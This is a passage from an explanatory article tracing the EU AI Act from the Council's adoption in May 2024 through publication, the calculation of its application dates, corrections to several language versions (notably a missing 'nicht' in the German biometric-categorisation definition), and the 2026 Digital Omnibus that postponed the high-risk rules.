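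A change of substance would still have been hard to make unnoticed in English. Both versions were public, and companies, campaigners and 27 governments had argued over individual words for three years. The lawyer-linguists worked for both Parliament and the Council, so staff from one institution could have spotted an alteration that favoured the other. Governments also had a strong reason to check, since the Council had yet to vote and its promise of 2 February did not cover changes of substance.

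Errors in the other language versions are a more realistic concern. Almost all the negotiation and public argument had been about the English text, and far fewer people were in a position to notice a mistake in the Latvian or Maltese version. Such a mistake would more probably be accidental than deliberate, but a court would have to deal with it either way. The EU had to correct the law again after publication, for instance through the Council of the EU's corrigendum of September 2025, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025).

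The Swiss data law site datenrecht.ch (2024) found that the last changes before the Council adopted the text in May were limited to footnotes, typing errors and lower-case letters in chapter headings.

Legally, the corrigendum did not create a second parliamentary decision. The corrected text sent to the ministers, Council of the EU document PE-CONS 24/24, cites only the "Position of the European Parliament of 13 March 2024" and then leaves a blank for the date of the Council's decision.

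## From Council adoption to entry into force, May to August 2024

Once the corrected text was ready, the Council could keep the promise its ambassadors had made to Parliament in February. On 14 May 2024, Council staff advised the ambassadors' committee, Coreper, that Parliament's position reflected the agreed compromise and "should, therefore, be acceptable to the Council". Coreper approved it the next day, and the Act became an "A" item for a meeting of ministers on 21 May.

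### The vote of 21 May

The ministers responsible for transport, telecommunications and energy had five laws to adopt that day, the AI Act and four on energy markets. The Council of the EU's *Draft Minutes* (2024) record Hungary voting against three of the energy laws, but no country voting against the AI Act. Agence Europe's *EU Council officially adopts AI Act* (2024) reports that the ministers approved the Act unanimously, though a qualified majority would have been enough. France, Germany, Italy and Austria, which together could have blocked the Act, all voted for it.

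Because the Act was an "A" item, the ministers did not debate it. Their approval completed the first-reading agreement. Neither Parliament nor the Council could then amend the text without a new legislative procedure, but the Act did not yet bind anyone.

### The Austrian and French statements

Austria and France both added statements to the Council's minutes, as governments can when they vote. These statements do not alter the law. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Antonissen* (1991) that judges cannot use such a statement to interpret a provision whose wording does not refer to it.

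Austria began its statement by questioning whether a law regulating a market should limit police work at all, since the need for AI and its risks differ so much between business and law enforcement. It also considered the exceptions to the ban on real-time biometric identification in public places too broad, despite the safeguards negotiators had added.

Austria wanted several other bans. In "post" biometric identification, police identify people afterwards, for instance from recorded footage. The Act treats this as high-risk, so police may use it under conditions, but Austria wanted it banned in principle. Austria also wanted to ban emotion recognition and biometric categorisation (sorting people into groups by their faces or other bodily data) in principle. The Act bans only some uses of these two technologies.

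These demands for more regulation of policing are in tension with Austria's first objection, in which it doubted that the Act should regulate policing. The Act expressly allows stricter national laws on remote biometric identification, so Austria can still impose tighter limits at home.

Austria's objections to regulatory sandboxes were about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Companies that follow the authorities' guidance in a sandbox in good faith do not have to pay fines. Austria pointed out that the GDPR contains no such exemption and that data protection authorities must be free to decide on fines independently.

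Austria also criticised Article 59(1), which lets developers in a sandbox reuse personal data collected for another purpose, as a "blanket, indiscriminate and horizontal authorisation". That is an overstatement, because the article covers only systems that serve a substantial public interest in certain fields, such as health or transport, and only if anonymised or synthetic data would not be enough. Austria argued more convincingly that people cannot foresee such reuse when they hand over their data.

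Austria's last objection, about consumers, was that the Commission could not add virtual assistants or connected products to Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, even if it came to regard them as high-risk. The Commission may add uses only within the eight areas already on the list.

Austria's statement exists in versions with different article numbers. The Council of the EU's *Statement by Austria* (2024), circulated on 14 May, contained no French statement. The Council added one in a revised document on 15 May, but Austria's text still cited Articles 5(1)(d), 53(4) and 54(1), the numbers from before the March renumbering. Austria probably drafted its objections from the January text.

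The final version gives the correct article numbers, 5(1)(h), 57(12) and 59(1). They appear in the English minutes and in a second revision, which is available in Portuguese as the Council of the EU's *Projeto de Regulamento do Parlamento Europeu e do Conselho* (2024).

France's statement was shorter and, unlike Austria's, did not criticise any article. France welcomed the Act as "the first building block of AI regulation on a global scale" and asked for it to be implemented in a way that would help innovation in Europe. It also repeated its support for the Commission's February declaration, including the promise to keep the criteria for classifying general-purpose models up to date.

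### Signature and publication

The presidents of Parliament and the Council signed the Act on 13 June 2024, four days after the European elections. Its full title therefore uses the date of signature rather than 21 May, when the ministers voted.

The word "adopted" causes some confusion because it is used in two senses. The minutes of 21 May use it for the ministers' vote. The Council of the EU's *Monthly Summary of Council Acts* (2024), however, states in a footnote that a law made under the ordinary legislative procedure counts as adopted only after the presidents and secretaries-general of both institutions have signed it. Sources that give 13 June as the adoption date use the word in this second sense.

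The EU published the Act in the Official Journal in 24 languages on 12 July, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. On the day of the vote, Agence Europe had expected publication "very shortly", but it took 52 days. The wait was not exceptional, as two gas market laws that ministers had adopted at the same meeting appeared three days after the AI Act, though a directive on the electricity market was out by 26 June.

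### Counting the days

The Act entered into force on 1 August, the twentieth day after publication. The day of publication does not count, so 13 July was the first day.

The negotiators had agreed on periods that would run from entry into force. The published Act converts them into calendar dates in Article 113:

| Original application date | Time after entry into force | Main rules that apply from then |
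|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | 6 months | Definitions and banned practices |
| 2 August 2025 | 12 months | Duties for general-purpose models, supervisory bodies and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | 24 months | Most other rules, including those for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2027 | 36 months | Rules for high-risk AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices |

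All four dates fall on the 2nd, although the Act entered into force on the 1st. The Act does not give a reason, but the EU's general rules on time limits, Regulation No 1182/71, probably explain it. Under those rules, a period of months that runs from an event excludes the day of the event and ends at the close of the same date in the final month. Twenty-four months from 1 August 2024 therefore end at the end of 1 August 2026, and the duties begin on 2 August.

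Because every period ran from entry into force, the seven weeks between the ministers' vote and publication also delayed all the later dates.

### Corrections to the published text

The linguistic check in April 2024 missed some mistakes. Between September 2025 and April 2026 the Council circulated at least four sets of corrections, which together affected 11 of the 24 language versions, but not the English one.

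The first set of corrections, the Council of the EU's *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments* (2025), is dated 17 September 2025 and covers nine languages. The Council's legal service classed the mistakes as obvious errors, gave governments eight days to comment, and sent the corrections to Parliament.

The most serious mistake was in the German version of Article 3(40), which defines a biometric categorisation system. The English definition covers AI systems that assign people to categories based on their biometric data, unless this is ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons. This exception could cover an online shop's filter that analyses a customer's face to show how a pair of glasses would look.

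The German text omitted "nicht" ("not"), which reversed the exception. It defined a biometric categorisation system as one that was ancillary to another service and strictly necessary. Read literally, it covered the shop's filter but not software built specifically to sort people by ethnicity from their photographs. The Act bans biometric categorisation that infers characteristics such as ethnicity or religion, so the mistake affected the scope of that ban.

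That ban had applied since 2 February 2025, but the correction appeared only on 9 October 2025, in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Berichtigung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689 des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates* (2025). The ban was therefore in force with a faulty German definition for just over eight months, and the Act's rules on penalties also applied for the last two.

The corrected German sentence is still not quite clear. The added "nicht" ("not") is in the first half of the condition, about ancillary functions, while the second half still reads "and is strictly necessary for objective technical reasons". Read strictly, the sentence could mean that a system must be strictly necessary to count as biometric categorisation, which is not what the English text means.

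The same corrections fixed another German mistake, in the rule for high-risk systems already on the market. The rule is meant to cover all "operators", including the companies that develop and sell the systems, but the German text used "Betreiber", the Act's German word for those who only use them.

The Spanish correction was milder, more a change of terminology than the repair of an obvious error. It changed the Act's word for a deepfake from "ultrasuplantación", roughly "ultra-impersonation", to "ultrafalsificación", or "ultra-forgery". The new word fits the definition better, since deepfakes under the Act can also show objects, places and events, which nobody can impersonate. The duty to disclose deepfakes stayed the same.

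The Dutch text was also missing a "not", in recital 19, which explains what counts as a publicly accessible space. That term determines where the ban on real-time biometric identification by police applies. The Dutch recital included online spaces "because they are not physical spaces". The Council of the EU's notice of 12 December 2025 added the "niet". This error was less dangerous than the German one because the sentence made little sense as it stood, recitals do not create obligations, and the binding definition in Article 3 refers to physical places.

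Article 19(1) requires providers of high-risk systems, the companies that develop them or have them developed, to keep the logs that the systems generate automatically. The Czech version mistakenly gave this duty to users, according to the Council of the EU's notice of 16 March 2026. The error would have mattered more if it had lasted, but the Council circulated the correction before the duty applied. Other corrections were trivial. In the Dutch version, for instance, two consecutive paragraphs of Article 73 were both numbered 11, according to the Council's notice of 17 April 2026.

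### When language versions conflict

No language version of an EU law takes precedence over the others, not even the one in which the negotiators worked. In *CILFIT* (1982), the Court of Justice held that all versions are equally authentic and that interpreting EU law requires comparing them. If they differ, judges look at the purpose and general scheme of the rules (*Bouchereau*, 1977) rather than simply counting how many versions support each reading.

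A German court applying Article 3(40) before the correction should therefore have compared the German text with other language versions, such as the English, and found that the German contradicted them. The purpose of the rules would have resolved the contradiction, because a ban on sorting people by ethnicity would achieve very little if it covered only incidental functions of other services and left out systems built to do the sorting. The court would very probably have applied the definition as if it included "nicht".

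This solution is harder on those who must obey the law. A small company in Germany can hardly be expected to check 23 other language versions before relying on the German one. If an authority had fined it for breaking a rule missing from the German text, the company could have objected that the law must state clearly what it punishes. A corrigendum removes the problem for the future, but that objection would still apply to the months before the correction.

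### The new dates of 2026

A corrigendum cannot change a law's substance, so the EU needed a new law to move the AI Act's application dates. It passed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*National Law Review*, 2026) describes as the first substantive amendment of the Act.

Recital 40 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) gives the legislators' reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. The standards and guidance meant to help companies comply were behind schedule, as were the national authorities that would supervise them. The legislators argued that keeping the original date would have raised the cost of compliance considerably.

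| Rules | Date set in 2024 | Date since the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Articles 102 to 110, which amend other EU laws | 2 August 2026 | 27 July 2026 |

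The rules for Annex III uses were postponed by 16 months and those for products by 12. The postponement covers the classification of high-risk systems, the requirements they must meet and the duties of the companies involved. The bans adopted in 2024 and the duties for general-purpose models already applied, and 2 August 2026 remained the general application date for the rest of the Act.

The presidents signed the Omnibus on 8 July 2026 and the EU published it on 24 July. With the usual 20-day wait, it would have entered into force on 13 August, and companies would have had to comply with the high-risk rules for Annex III systems from the original deadline of 2 August until the EU suspended them eleven days later. The legislators therefore set entry into force for the third day after publication, 27 July, and justified the urgency by citing the "imminent general application" of the AI Act.

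The postponement also lets more systems avoid the high-risk rules for longer. Under the 2024 text, a high-risk system already on the market before 2 August 2026 had to comply only if its design changed significantly after that date. The cut-off is now the date on which the high-risk rules begin to apply, according to the Official Journal of the European Union. A recruitment tool first sold in November 2027 can therefore stay on the market without complying, as can later copies of the same model, as long as its design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, a deadline the Omnibus did not change.
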